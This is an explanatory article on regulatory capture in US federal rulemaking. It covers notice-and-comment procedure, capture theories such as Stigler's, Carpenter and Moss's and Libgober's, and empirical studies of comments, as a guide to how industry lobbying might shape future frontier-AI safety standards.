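# Regulatory capture and AI safety standards: what lobbying of US rulemaking agencies shows about who would shape them

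## How US agencies make rules, and what counts as capture

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies fill in most of the detail. A statute may require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep rivers clean, and the agency then decides by rule which discharges count, how much of each a factory may release, and when the limits take effect. Agencies issued 3,410 new rules in 2015, roughly thirty for every law Congress passed that year, according to Yackee's *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), a review of political science research.

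Firms that must obey these rules lobby agencies to narrow them, grant exemptions or drop them. Regulatory capture, the worst outcome of this lobbying, occurs when a regulated industry causes a lasting shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars have argued since the 1950s over how common capture is. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because members of Congress have introduced bills that would give federal agencies safety powers over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that develop them.

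### One rule, from statute to court

Agencies usually make binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal, take written comments, consider them and issue a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out this procedure, which also applies when an agency amends or repeals a rule. For example, if the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, wanted to require stronger doors, it would usually publish the proposed requirement and consider comments before making it binding.

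An agency can make rules only under powers that Congress has delegated to it by statute, and its proposal must cite the law it relies on. Congress delegates largely because agencies have the technical staff to work out details, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. A valid rule binds the public and the courts just as a statute does. Some statutes order an agency to write a rule, and others merely permit it. West and Raso, whose study Yackee reviews, found that statutes specifically required fewer than half of the rules they examined. For the rest, the agency could lawfully have issued no rule, so opponents could lobby it not to act.

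NHTSA's engineers, economists and lawyers then draft the proposal out of public view. Drafting settles a great deal, because proposals that were once short and vague are now often fully formed policy documents, as Yackee notes. While the staff are drafting, a car manufacturer may call, send test data or ask for a meeting. Lawyers call this an ex parte contact, meaning a private communication between an agency and an interested party, outside the public comment file. Such contacts are common at this stage, and the agency may well want them, since the manufacturer knows what a stronger door weighs and costs. NHTSA could also ask everyone for views before a proposal exists by publishing an advance notice, but the APA does not require one.

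If the draft is "significant", it goes next to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before publication. President Reagan set up this review in 1981, and an order that President Clinton signed in 1993 still governs it, with amendments. A rule is significant if it affects the economy by $100 million a year or more, raises new legal or policy issues, or touches the president's priorities. OIRA decides which rules qualify. Independent commissions, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, were exempt from this review until 2025. For the costliest rules, the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA examines that analysis, sends the draft to other departments and checks it against the president's policy. In data that Haeder and Yackee collected, OIRA returned about three-quarters of proposals with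 suggested changes, and agencies sometimes withdraw a proposal after review. Manufacturers, insurers and safety groups can ask OIRA for a meeting while it has the draft.

The agency then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days. The comments go into the docket, the public file of a rulemaking or other agency inquiry. The law lets anyone comment but does not require the agency to do what commenters ask. Most commenters represent organised interests, because writing a useful comment takes expertise and someone has to be watching for the notice.

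When NHTSA issues a final rule, it must also publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. Since the 1970s, courts have read the APA as requiring agencies to explain their reasoning in some depth, and an agency that fails to address a serious objection risks losing the rule in court. A well-documented technical comment therefore poses a legal threat as well as making an argument, and groups often comment partly to put their objection on record for a later appeal.

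After a second OIRA review, the agency issues the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. A manufacturer that still objects can sue, as can a safety group that thinks the rule is too weak. Judges may strike the rule down if it is arbitrary or capricious, exceeds the statute or violates a constitutional right, or if the agency skipped a required procedure. They may also order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed. Congress can overturn the rule with a fast-track resolution or use a spending bill to forbid the agency to spend money on it.

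The table follows the sequence of steps in Dudley's *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (2021) and adds who has access at each.

| Step | Who can reach the people deciding | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone who lobbies Congress | Hearings, bill texts and votes, but not private meetings |
| Drafting | Anyone the agency agrees to talk to | Usually nothing, unless the agency publishes an advance notice |
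| First OIRA review | Other departments, and outsiders who ask for a meeting | A log of meetings with outsiders and the papers they hand over, but no transcript |
| Comment period | Anyone, in writing | The proposal and the comments |
| Revision | Agency staff, and outsiders where the agency allows late contacts | Notes of late meetings, where the agency's own policy requires them |
| Second OIRA review | The same people as in the first | The same log |
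| Final publication | Nobody; the agency has decided | The rule, the reasons and the answers to comments |
| Courts and Congress | Parties to a lawsuit, and anyone who lobbies Congress | Court filings, judgments and votes |

### What else agencies publish

Much of what agencies publish is not a binding rule. In guidance, an agency explains how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. Agencies can issue guidance without notice or a comment period, and it does not have the force of law, though a firm that depends on the agency's goodwill may follow it anyway. A voluntary standard describes good practice, and nobody has to adopt it unless a later rule or contract requires it. The federal framework for testing the hacking abilities of AI models is voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

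A request for information is a call for public comment that proposes no rule. Its docket looks much like a rulemaking docket, with the same companies and trade associations in it, so it is easy to read too much into one. When an agency has proposed a rule, a researcher can compare the text before and after the comments, but a request for information has no earlier text and often no later one.

Some binding rules skip the comment stage too. The APA exempts matters involving a military or foreign affairs function, and it lets an agency issue a final rule without comment when the full procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

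### Carve-outs and blocking

A firm that dislikes a rule rarely needs to defeat all of it. It may do just as well by getting a carve-out, which is an exemption, threshold or definition that excludes particular firms, products or activities. For example, the door standard might apply only to manufacturers that sell more than 10,000 cars a year, or it might define "car" to exclude pickup trucks.

In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) made the first systematic count of such provisions. They distinguish carve-outs, which are written into a rule, from waivers, which an agency grants case by case. To count both, they searched federal statutes and regulations for words that impose or lift obligations, and found about one that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. Some exceptions leave the rule applying to few cases. Medical devices in principle need a full review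 of safety and effectiveness, but a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market can take a shorter route, and only about 1% of devices go through the full review. Carve-outs can have good reasons, such as sparing small firms a cost that would add little safety. But the law restrains agencies less when they lift obligations than when they impose them, and Coglianese and colleagues argue that this leaves room for undue business influence.

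Blocking means keeping a rule or provision from being proposed, or having it removed before the rule is final. If a provision is removed after the proposal is published, anyone can find the change by comparing the proposal with the final rule. But a phone call that persuades an agency not to start a rule leaves almost no record, so it won't show up in evidence drawn from dockets. Yackee surveyed people who had taken part early in rulemakings at the Department of Transportation and found signs that private lobbying before the proposal does block rules, an effect Yackee calls "agenda blocking".

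### Responsiveness, influence and capture

If the proposed car door rule gave manufacturers two years to comply, their comments asked for four, and the final rule allowed four, then the agency was responsive, because its decision moved in the direction the commenters wanted. Influence is a stronger claim, that the rule would have been different without the lobbying. If NHTSA's own engineers had independently worked out that retooling a factory takes four years, and the agency would have allowed four years anyway, then it was responsive but the manufacturers had no influence. Even when lobbying does influence a rule, the public may benefit, for example if a two-year deadline would have led to badly made doors.

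Capture is a much bigger accusation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that most later work starts from, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should, on their account, do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is in the case at hand, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
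2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to get it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People who allege capture tend to skip the third step. They show only that an industry gained from a rule or had a motive to want it. Coglianese and colleagues describe a case in which this could mislead. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements. Ships went on discharging ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades, which brought in zebra mussels that clog drainage pipes and do millions of dollars of damage a year. Shipowners saved money and the public paid, so the first two parts of the test look easy to meet. But an EPA official later said the agency had exempted ships because it did not think the area important at the time. If that is right,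 the exemption was a bad mistake that happened to suit an industry, rather than a result of capture. Showing capture would require evidence of what shipowners asked for and what the agency did in response.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose an agency left alone would have written rules worth $1 billion a year to the public after costs (the figures are invented). If industry pressure reduces that to $600 million, the agency is weakly captured, because the public has lost something but is still better off than with no regulation. If the rules end up costing the public more than they give, perhaps because they keep out cheaper competitors and make nobody safer, capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish or replace them. The degree of capture depends on what the public receives rather than on the regulator's loyalties, so a rule written entirely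 to please an industry can still count as weak capture if the public comes out ahead. Judging from case studies rather than a count, Moss and Carpenter suspect in the book's conclusion that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

Older writers worried mostly about firms that used regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation weaker, on paper or in enforcement, than lawmakers intended or than would serve the public interest. This kind matters especially for carve-outs and blocking, and they think most of the recent complaints about capture are of this kind.

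The test is very hard to pass. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, the editors more or less concede that no case meets it without controversy. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find industry's part hard to prove. They accept that they may miss real cases. In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), a chapter in the same book, Yackee complains that the field lacks a clear definition of capture and a common way to identify it.

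Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture more loosely, as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare, without explicitly requiring proof of intent. They also call industry participation an important part of making policy. Reiss (2014) similarly objects to using "capture" for any close relationship between an agency and an industry, because the label implies in advance that the relationship is bad and hides the benefits of working together. The strict test seems better, because regulators have to talk to the firms they regulate, and if access or agreement counted as proof, we would find capture nearly everywhere. Under the strict test, however, a lot of evidence about lobbying, some of it striking, will establish influence, or only responsiveness, rather than capture.

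No federal agency yet has the authority to propose a general safety rule for frontier AI models, take comments on it and enforce the result, so evidence from other industries can only indicate what lobbying would do if Congress granted that authority. In September 2026 Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* described bills that would give new responsibilities to the Departments of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, but none had enough support to advance. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the agenda of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Until a bill passes, federal safety standards rest on voluntary arrangements, chiefly model testing by CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre, and an accord that six companies signed in September, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.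 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with cars, for which NHTSA runs the crash tests, publishes the results and prescribes the standards. The federal government does have other powers over AI companies. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for two of its models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, regards the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models as effectively a licensing system. California, New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

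## What theories of capture predict

Theorists disagree about how industries shape agency rules in their favor, and each theory predicts a different pattern in the dockets, meeting logs and rule texts. The oldest theories begin with who has a reason to lobby.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Suppose an agency proposes a safety rule that would cost three firms $300 million each and be worth $10 to each of 150 million people (the figures are invented). The public would gain $1.5 billion and the firms would lose $900 million, so the country would be $600 million better off.

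Now suppose that a $5 million lobbying campaign, for or against the rule, would shift its chance of survival by five percentage points. A firm that paid for a campaign against the rule would gain $15 million on average (5% of $300 million), so it would hire the lobbyists even if the other two firms contributed nothing. A campaign in favour would be worth $75 million to the public as a whole but only 50 cents to each person, so no individual would pay for it. Asking everyone for a dollar wouldn't help much, because each dollar would be worth only about a hundred-thousandth of a cent to the person who gave it.

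The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few parties with large stakes organise more easily than many people with small ones, because people share in a collective benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, the industry gives a political party votes and money, and gets the use of the state's power to coerce in return. Voters tolerate a policy that costs each of them a little because learning about it isn't worth the effort. Stigler expected industries to prefer control over entry to their market over cash subsidies, since a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. Oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion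 a year in higher prices, though half that sum in cash would have been as attractive to them.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The bargain he described is with parties and legislators more than with agency staff, so his theory is a better guide to who will lobby than to what happens to a proposal after the comments come in.

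Stigler's own evidence was mixed. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, since trucks competed mainly for short hauls. These three factors together explained half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler thought this put the railways' involvement beyond dispute. But he inferred their lobbying from the content of the rule, which would not satisfy the third step of Carpenter and Moss's test. Lower limits in states with poor roads also look like an ordinary way to protect the roads. His results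 on occupational licensing were weaker, with fewer than half of the estimates statistically significant.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why industries seldom get everything they want. In Peltzman's model, the regulator sets the price that wins the most political support from consumers, who want it low, and firms, which want it high. Near the price that would maximise the industry's profit, a small increase adds almost nothing to profit but still angers consumers, so the regulator sets a lower price. This suggests that a regulator would weaken the safety rule above rather than drop it, if weakening it would remove most of the firms' opposition. Peltzman also expected regulators to lean towards producers in recessions and towards consumers in booms.

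It would count against these theories if people with small, scattered stakes lobbied about as heavily as firms do, or if industries did no better against scattered opponents than against organised ones. Stigler tested the second possibility and found that veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers with reason to resist higher fees, won licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2024) have since assembled data that could test the first. It covers more than 260,000 comments on rules made under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and over 6,000 organisations that lobbied on them.

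Later deregulation counts against Stigler's stronger claim. Congress ended entry control for airlines in 1978 and loosened it for trucking in 1980, over the objections of most airlines and truckers. An appraisal in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Scattered interests also sometimes organise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Judge-Lord quotes in *Policy Influence*, described agencies created by public campaigns against an industry. Wilson thought these agencies were precarious because the campaigners may lose interest and leave them alone with a hostile industry. If Wilson is right, industry should gain influence as public attention fades.

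### Agencies that depend on firms for facts

Lobbying power can also come from knowing things the agency doesn't. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). For example, a utility's costs might be either $80 million or $100 million a year. Congress cannot tell which, so it has to let the firm collect $100 million, because a high-cost firm would otherwise shut down. A low-cost firm then keeps $20 million it did not need. Congress sets up an agency to investigate, and the agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low, which in the model it can hide but cannot invent. The firm would pay up to $20 million for the agency's silence, perhaps by offering officials jobs later.

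Congress can respond by rewarding officials who bring proof, or by changing the regulation so that a low-cost firm gains less from hiding its costs. The firm has power because only the agency could expose it. Industry should therefore do worse where an agency runs its own tests and publishes the results, or where rivals and safety groups can get the same data. If agencies with good independent data gave way to industry just as often, hidden information would not be the explanation.

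An agency that depends on outsiders for facts may still get better information from them than elected leaders could. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models an agency whose policy preferences give it this advantage. If the model is right, Congress might delegate to an agency partly to protect itself from capture.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how parties gain control of a rulemaking through the volume and complexity of the information they send. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but doesn't require senders to be brief. Over the life of a rule, the staff may face letters, calls, meetings, formal comments, petitions to reconsider and notices of appeal. Public interest groups have to read all this too if they want to answer it, and as the issues multiply they run out of time,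 money or expertise. A party can therefore win without persuading anyone, by wearing the others down until they give in.

Wagner thinks information capture works even against officials determined to resist it, and that it can happen without anyone intending it, since each firm may send more information simply to protect itself. It therefore fits awkwardly with Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent, even though a rule that comes to favour industry because everyone else dropped out may be just as bad for the public.

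If Wagner is right, rules should favor industry most when their dockets are long and technical, and fewer public groups should take part as a rulemaking goes on. This is hard to test because the most complex rules also tend to have the most money at stake, so Olson's theory would predict a similar pattern. A researcher would need to compare rules that cost about the same but differ in complexity.

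### Court review and the legal record

Pierce (2012) argues in *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review) that judicial review mostly helps the companies that must obey the rule, although many supporters of regulation regard it as a protection for everyone. Regulated firms can pay lawyers, engineers and economists, so they file most of the detailed comments that an agency must answer or risk losing in court. The agency runs no such risk if it ignores a citizen's letter complaining that the rule is too weak. It therefore spends its effort on the firms' points and has a reason to concede some of them.

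Pierce also blames the procedure for adding years to contested rules. As a contrast, he cites the Steamboat Safety Commission of the 1850s, which made rules without a comment procedure or court review. Its rules cut steamboat explosions by more than 80% in under three years. This one case cannot tell us much about the effect of court review, because an agency from the 1850s differs from a modern one in so many other ways.

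Some evidence contradicts a simple version of the theory, in which firms win by threatening to sue. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, found that most comments supply information and few threaten the agency with courts or Congress. Still, a detailed technical comment can support a later lawsuit without mentioning one. A better test would compare rules that courts can readily review with similar rules that they cannot. If both kinds favoured industry equally, judicial review could hardly be the cause.

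The usual remedy for suspected capture is more procedure. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley accepts that strict procedures can discourage capture but thinks they do so less directly than their defenders suppose. If Pierce is right, some of these procedures make capture worse.

### Firms that want regulation

Instead of trying to weaken or escape a costly rule, a firm may gain by supporting one that hurts its competitors more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Suppose a crash-testing requirement costs every car manufacturer $20 million a year. A company that sells a million cars a year pays $20 per car, while one that sells 10,000 pays $2,000. If the small company has to raise its prices or close, the large one may win enough customers to more than recover its testing costs.

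This can happen even when the rule is not a sham. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's example of drug approval, in which established companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can. Peltzman also links the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank rules to the exit of many smaller banks. Some critics, including Dickinson (2026) in *Law Proofing the Future*, make the same charge about AI. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

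Much of the lobbying in such cases pits firms against each other. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) describes how the Dodd-Frank Act put the Federal Reserve in charge of regulating debit card networks and let it decide what counted as one. Visa and Mastercard clearly did. They asked the Fed to include American Express, PayPal and LevelUp, which handled similar payments without going through each party's bank. The Fed left those companies out, which was a win for them and a loss for Visa and Mastercard. It is hard to say that "the industry" won or lost, and any measure of capture that treats an industry as one party will miss such disputes.

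Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how firms like these find allies. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they could sell liquor illegally while legal sellers were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers stayed out of sight. But the bootleggers would not have wanted a law that stopped people drinking, so the details of a rule may reveal more than the list of its supporters.

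Theories of this kind predict that large incumbents will support rules with high fixed costs, that smaller rivals will oppose them, and that fewer firms will enter the market afterwards. It would be evidence against these theories if large firms fought such rules or asked for exemptions for their small competitors. A large firm's support proves little on its own, since the firm may think the rule is right or fear a stricter one.

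### Agencies with reputations to protect

An agency may also favour established firms without any firm having influenced it. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that agencies work hard to protect their reputations with audiences including Congress, the courts, scientists, the press and the firms they regulate. The FDA is visibly at fault when it approves a drug that kills people, but the people who die because it delayed a good drug are mostly unknown unless patients organise and reporters take up their cause. The theory therefore predicts quicker reviews of drugs for diseases with active patient groups and heavy press coverage.

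*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that responds to patients and not to manufacturers. The first drug for a disease can still get a faster review than later ones, because patients push less hard for new drugs once they have a treatment. Someone looking only at approval times would see an agency that protects early entrants from competition, and might well conclude that manufacturers had captured it.

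Reputation also gives agencies a reason to listen to more than one side. In the debit card article, Libgober suggests that an energetic agency will court several interest groups so that it doesn't depend on any one for political support, and that a reputation for impartiality helps it do this.

An agency that guards its reputation should concede less to industry when the public is watching and would blame it for the result. Evidence that press attention makes no difference would weaken the theory. But firms are also one of an agency's audiences, so researchers can explain almost any concession afterwards as an attempt to impress them. The theory is testable only if researchers specify in advance which audience matters most for a given rule.

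### Strategic proposals

Many studies of comments compare a proposed rule with the final one to see whose requests account for the changes. Libgober's *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020) shows that this can mislead, because the agency knows comments are coming when it writes the proposal and groups choose whether to comment.

Judge-Lord's *Formalizing the Theory*, which is based on an earlier draft of the model, sets out the assumptions. Each group has an ideal rule, and its loss grows with the square of the distance between that ideal and the final rule. The agency has its own views but also gives each group's loss a fixed weight, and these weights represent its bias. The agency can only guess what some groups want. A group comments if it expects to gain more by informing the agency than the comment costs.

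In a simplified version of the car door rule, the only question is how many months manufacturers get to comply. NHTSA's engineers think 12 is best. A safety group wants 6, and the agency knows this. The manufacturer wants either 12 or 36, depending on how hard its factory is to retool, and the agency doesn't know which. The agency gives its own view a weight of 1, the safety group's 2 and the manufacturer's 1, so it leans towards safety.

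With squared losses, the agency's best choice is the weighted average of the ideals. To keep the example simple, let it propose the deadline it would adopt if nobody commented. A manufacturer that needed 36 months would speak up, so silence would mean 12, and the proposal is:

(1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 12) ÷ 4 = 9 months

In fact the manufacturer needs 36. Its loss under the proposal is 27 squared, or 729. If it comments, the agency learns the true figure and changes the deadline:

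(1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 36) ÷ 4 = 15 months

The manufacturer's loss falls by 288, to 21 squared, or 441, so it comments as long as doing so costs less than 288. The safety group can't tell the agency anything new, so it doesn't spend money on commenting.

The docket now holds one comment, from business, and the agency has moved the deadline six months in the direction business asked for. The manufacturer influenced the rule, since the deadline would have been nine months without its comment. But the agency gave the safety group twice the manufacturer's weight throughout, and the final deadline is much closer to what the group wanted. If the agency had known about the factory from the start, it would have proposed 15 months, nobody would have commented, and it would have adopted the same final rule without changing its proposal.

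Capture, meanwhile, could leave no trace. Suppose another agency gives the manufacturer a weight of 4 and the safety group and itself 1 each, and already knows about the factory. It proposes 27 months:

(1 × 12 + 1 × 6 + 4 × 36) ÷ 6 = 27 months

If nobody has anything new to tell a captured agency, nobody comments and its final rule matches its proposal. A study that measured capture by how much rules changed between proposal and final version would then identify the wrong agency as captured.

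Judge-Lord objects that in this model a rule always changes if anyone comments on it, because nobody submits a comment that won't work. Real agencies often leave a rule unchanged after receiving comments. Groups may misjudge how much weight the agency gives them, or they may comment for other reasons, such as pleasing their members or keeping the right to sue. Judge-Lord would also let these weights change, for instance when a campaign brings in members of Congress who can punish the agency.

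Other writers suggest different motives for the agency's opening position. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites Shapiro's suggestion that agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can look responsive when they retreat. An agency that wanted 15 months might propose 9 for that reason. In Potter's *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (2013), the agency first sets its proposal to suit Congress and the president, then uses the comments to win concessions from them. *Feasibility and Feedback* (2026), a conference paper, extends this line of work to the length of the comment period.

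Libgober's account predicts that rules will change most when commenters give the agency facts it didn't already have. A researcher could test this by checking what the agency knew before the comments arrived. If agencies changed their rules just as much after comments that repeated what was already in the proposal, some other kind of pressure would have to explain the changes.

### Where the predictions differ

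Most of these theories are consistent with agencies changing rules in ways businesses wanted after businesses comment, so that pattern is not enough to tell which theory is right. The table lists predictions that could distinguish between them.

| Theory | What it predicts | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs, diffuse benefits | Firms with large stakes lobby most, and win most where opponents are scattered | Lobbying and comment records, matched to each group's gains and losses |
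| Hidden information | Industry wins less where the agency has its own evidence | Comparisons of agencies with and without independent testing |
| Information capture | The tilt towards industry grows with complexity as public groups drop out | Length and content of dockets, and who is still taking part at each stage |
| Court review | Rules that courts can review lean further towards firms that build a legal record | Similar rules with and without judicial review |
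| Raising rivals' costs | Incumbents support rules with high fixed costs, and fewer firms enter afterwards | Positions of large and small firms, and market entry before and after |
| Reputation | Agencies concede less when the public would notice and blame them | Press coverage, set against concessions in comparable rules |
| Strategic proposals | Rules move when comments bring new facts, whatever the agency's bias | Early drafts and internal files showing what the agency knew before it proposed |

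## Studies of written comments and the rules that followed

Much of what political scientists know about lobbying of federal agencies comes from written comments, because agencies publish them. The docket records what each group asked for, and the *Federal Register* contains the proposed and final rules, so researchers can compare them and look for patterns.

### How a comment study works

To test whether car manufacturers influenced the door standard, a researcher could read every comment and score it −1 if the commenter wanted a weaker rule, +1 if they wanted a stronger one and 0 if they wanted neither. The researcher would then score the change between the proposal and the final rule on the same scale. If NHTSA proposed a two-year deadline but allowed four years in the final rule, the score would be −1.

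One rule proves little, since NHTSA might have allowed four years anyway. The researcher therefore repeats the exercise for dozens of rules and tests whether rules tend to weaken when businesses ask for weaker ones, after controlling for what everyone else wanted. If they do, and requests from safety groups show no similar relationship with the outcome, researchers usually conclude that business has influence.

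Strictly, these findings are evidence of responsiveness. Treating them as evidence of influence requires assuming that nothing else affected both the comments and the rule. But if a proposal contains an expensive mistake, many firms will write in about it, and the agency's own staff may notice it too. Judge-Lord accepts in *Policy Influence* that studies like these need some assumption to infer from a group's success that the group caused it.

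Reading thousands of comments takes a long time, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to measure their influence. Some use plagiarism-detection software to measure how much wording a comment shares with the final rule. Others count how often the agency cites comments when it explains the rule, or check which individual requirements changed. These measures can give different results because an agency may cite a comment in order to reject it, copy a phrase that changes nothing, or give a company what it wanted in different words.

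### Whether businesses do better than other commenters

Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined the comments on a small number of rules and found no undue business influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) groups Golden's work with a 2002 article by Nixon, Howard and DeWitt on comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and notes that both found little evidence that taking part gave industry disproportionate influence.

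Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached the opposite conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on the content of final rules. The influence of businesses also grew with their share of the comments. They concluded that the comment process had generally not made rulemaking as democratic as some legal scholars had suggested.

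Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement. Suppose that agencies side with business in 60% of disputes and against it in the rest, a substantial tilt. A researcher who looked at ten disputes would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing business win five or fewer, and might well report no bias. With a hundred disputes, the chance of business winning half or fewer falls to about 3%. Golden's sample was small enough to miss a tilt of this size.

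A study's results also depend on which rules it samples. If business influence depends on the business share of comments, as Yackee and Yackee found, a small sample will give different results depending on whether other groups commented on those rules. The rules they studied drew about fifty comments each on average, so most probably received little public attention. If Wilson is right about fading public attention, we would expect industry to do well on such rules.

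Business comments may have succeeded in their study because firms pressured the agency, or simply because firms told it more that it didn't know. Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Topazian and colleagues of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, and firms are well placed to supply both. In Libgober's model, too, an agency that leans towards a safety group can change its proposals only when businesses comment. Yackee and Yackee therefore have good evidence that agencies responded to business, weaker evidence that business influenced them, and none that would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a shift away from a stated public interest.

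### Wealth

Sorting commenters into businesses and everyone else hides large differences within each group. JPMorgan is far larger than a community bank, and a national environmental organisation has far more lawyers than a neighbourhood association.

*Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, by Carpenter (2022) and co-authors including Judge-Lord and Libgober, uses the large set of Dodd-Frank comments that could test Olson's theory. It compares organisations' wealth with how often they took part and how far they succeeded in changing the rules. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and were more successful when they did. Organisations with more members were not more successful.

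These two advantages multiply. If a rich organisation is three times as likely to comment as a poor one, and twice as likely to get a change when it does, it is six times as likely to get a change overall (the figures are invented). A study of only the comments in the docket would measure only the twofold advantage. Carpenter's team thinks that inequality in the comment process "runs much deeper than previously appreciated" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*).

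Wealth seems to help mainly because it pays for legal and technical expertise. An agency that changes a rule after reading a well-researched comment may be doing its job, and the public may be better off. But the agency doesn't get equally good research from people who can't afford it, so it may correct the mistakes that hurt banks and leave the ones that hurt borrowers. This is close to Wagner's worry about information capture, though it can happen without anyone overwhelming the agency. All the data come from one law about one very rich industry, so the wealth gap may differ in size elsewhere.

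### Nonprofits with corporate donors

An agency that hears the same argument from a company and from a charity may reasonably give it more weight, since the charity has no obvious stake. Marianne Bertrand and co-authors, in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), asked whether companies take advantage of this. They matched the grants that corporate foundations gave to nonprofits with the comments that both had sent to federal agencies, and found three patterns:

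- Shortly after a nonprofit received a company's grant, it became more likely to comment on the rules that the company commented on.
- The nonprofit's comments were closer in wording to the company's than other nonprofits' comments on the same rule were.
- When a company's recent grantees had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's own comment.

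Companies naturally give money to charities that agree with them, which could explain some of the similarity, but a shared outlook would not by itself explain why a nonprofit starts commenting on the same rules as a company just after receiving its grant. The study still can't show that companies buy comments, because a grant may simply help a sympathetic nonprofit pay for the staff to write something it already believed.

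The third pattern is also weaker than it may seem, because it concerns the agency's explanation of the rule rather than the binding text, and an agency can discuss a company's argument at length before rejecting it. Bertrand and co-authors have better evidence that donations affect the comments agencies receive than that they affect agencies' decisions.

These results also cast some doubt on studies that compare "business" with "nonbusiness" comments. If some nonprofits in a docket are repeating their donors' arguments, a researcher who counts them as nonbusiness will underestimate how much of the docket comes from industry. When the agency then does what those nonprofits ask, the researcher will count it as a success for nonbusiness groups.

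### Coalitions and former officials

Groups often sign comments together, and Dwidar tested which coalitions have the most influence. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar describes a sample of about 350 rules proposed by about 90 agencies between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar chose interest groups first, then found the rules they had lobbied on. Commenters often suggest exact language, which agencies often adopt word for word, so Dwidar measured influence by how much wording a coalition's comment shared with the final rule, after removing headings, footnotes and common words.

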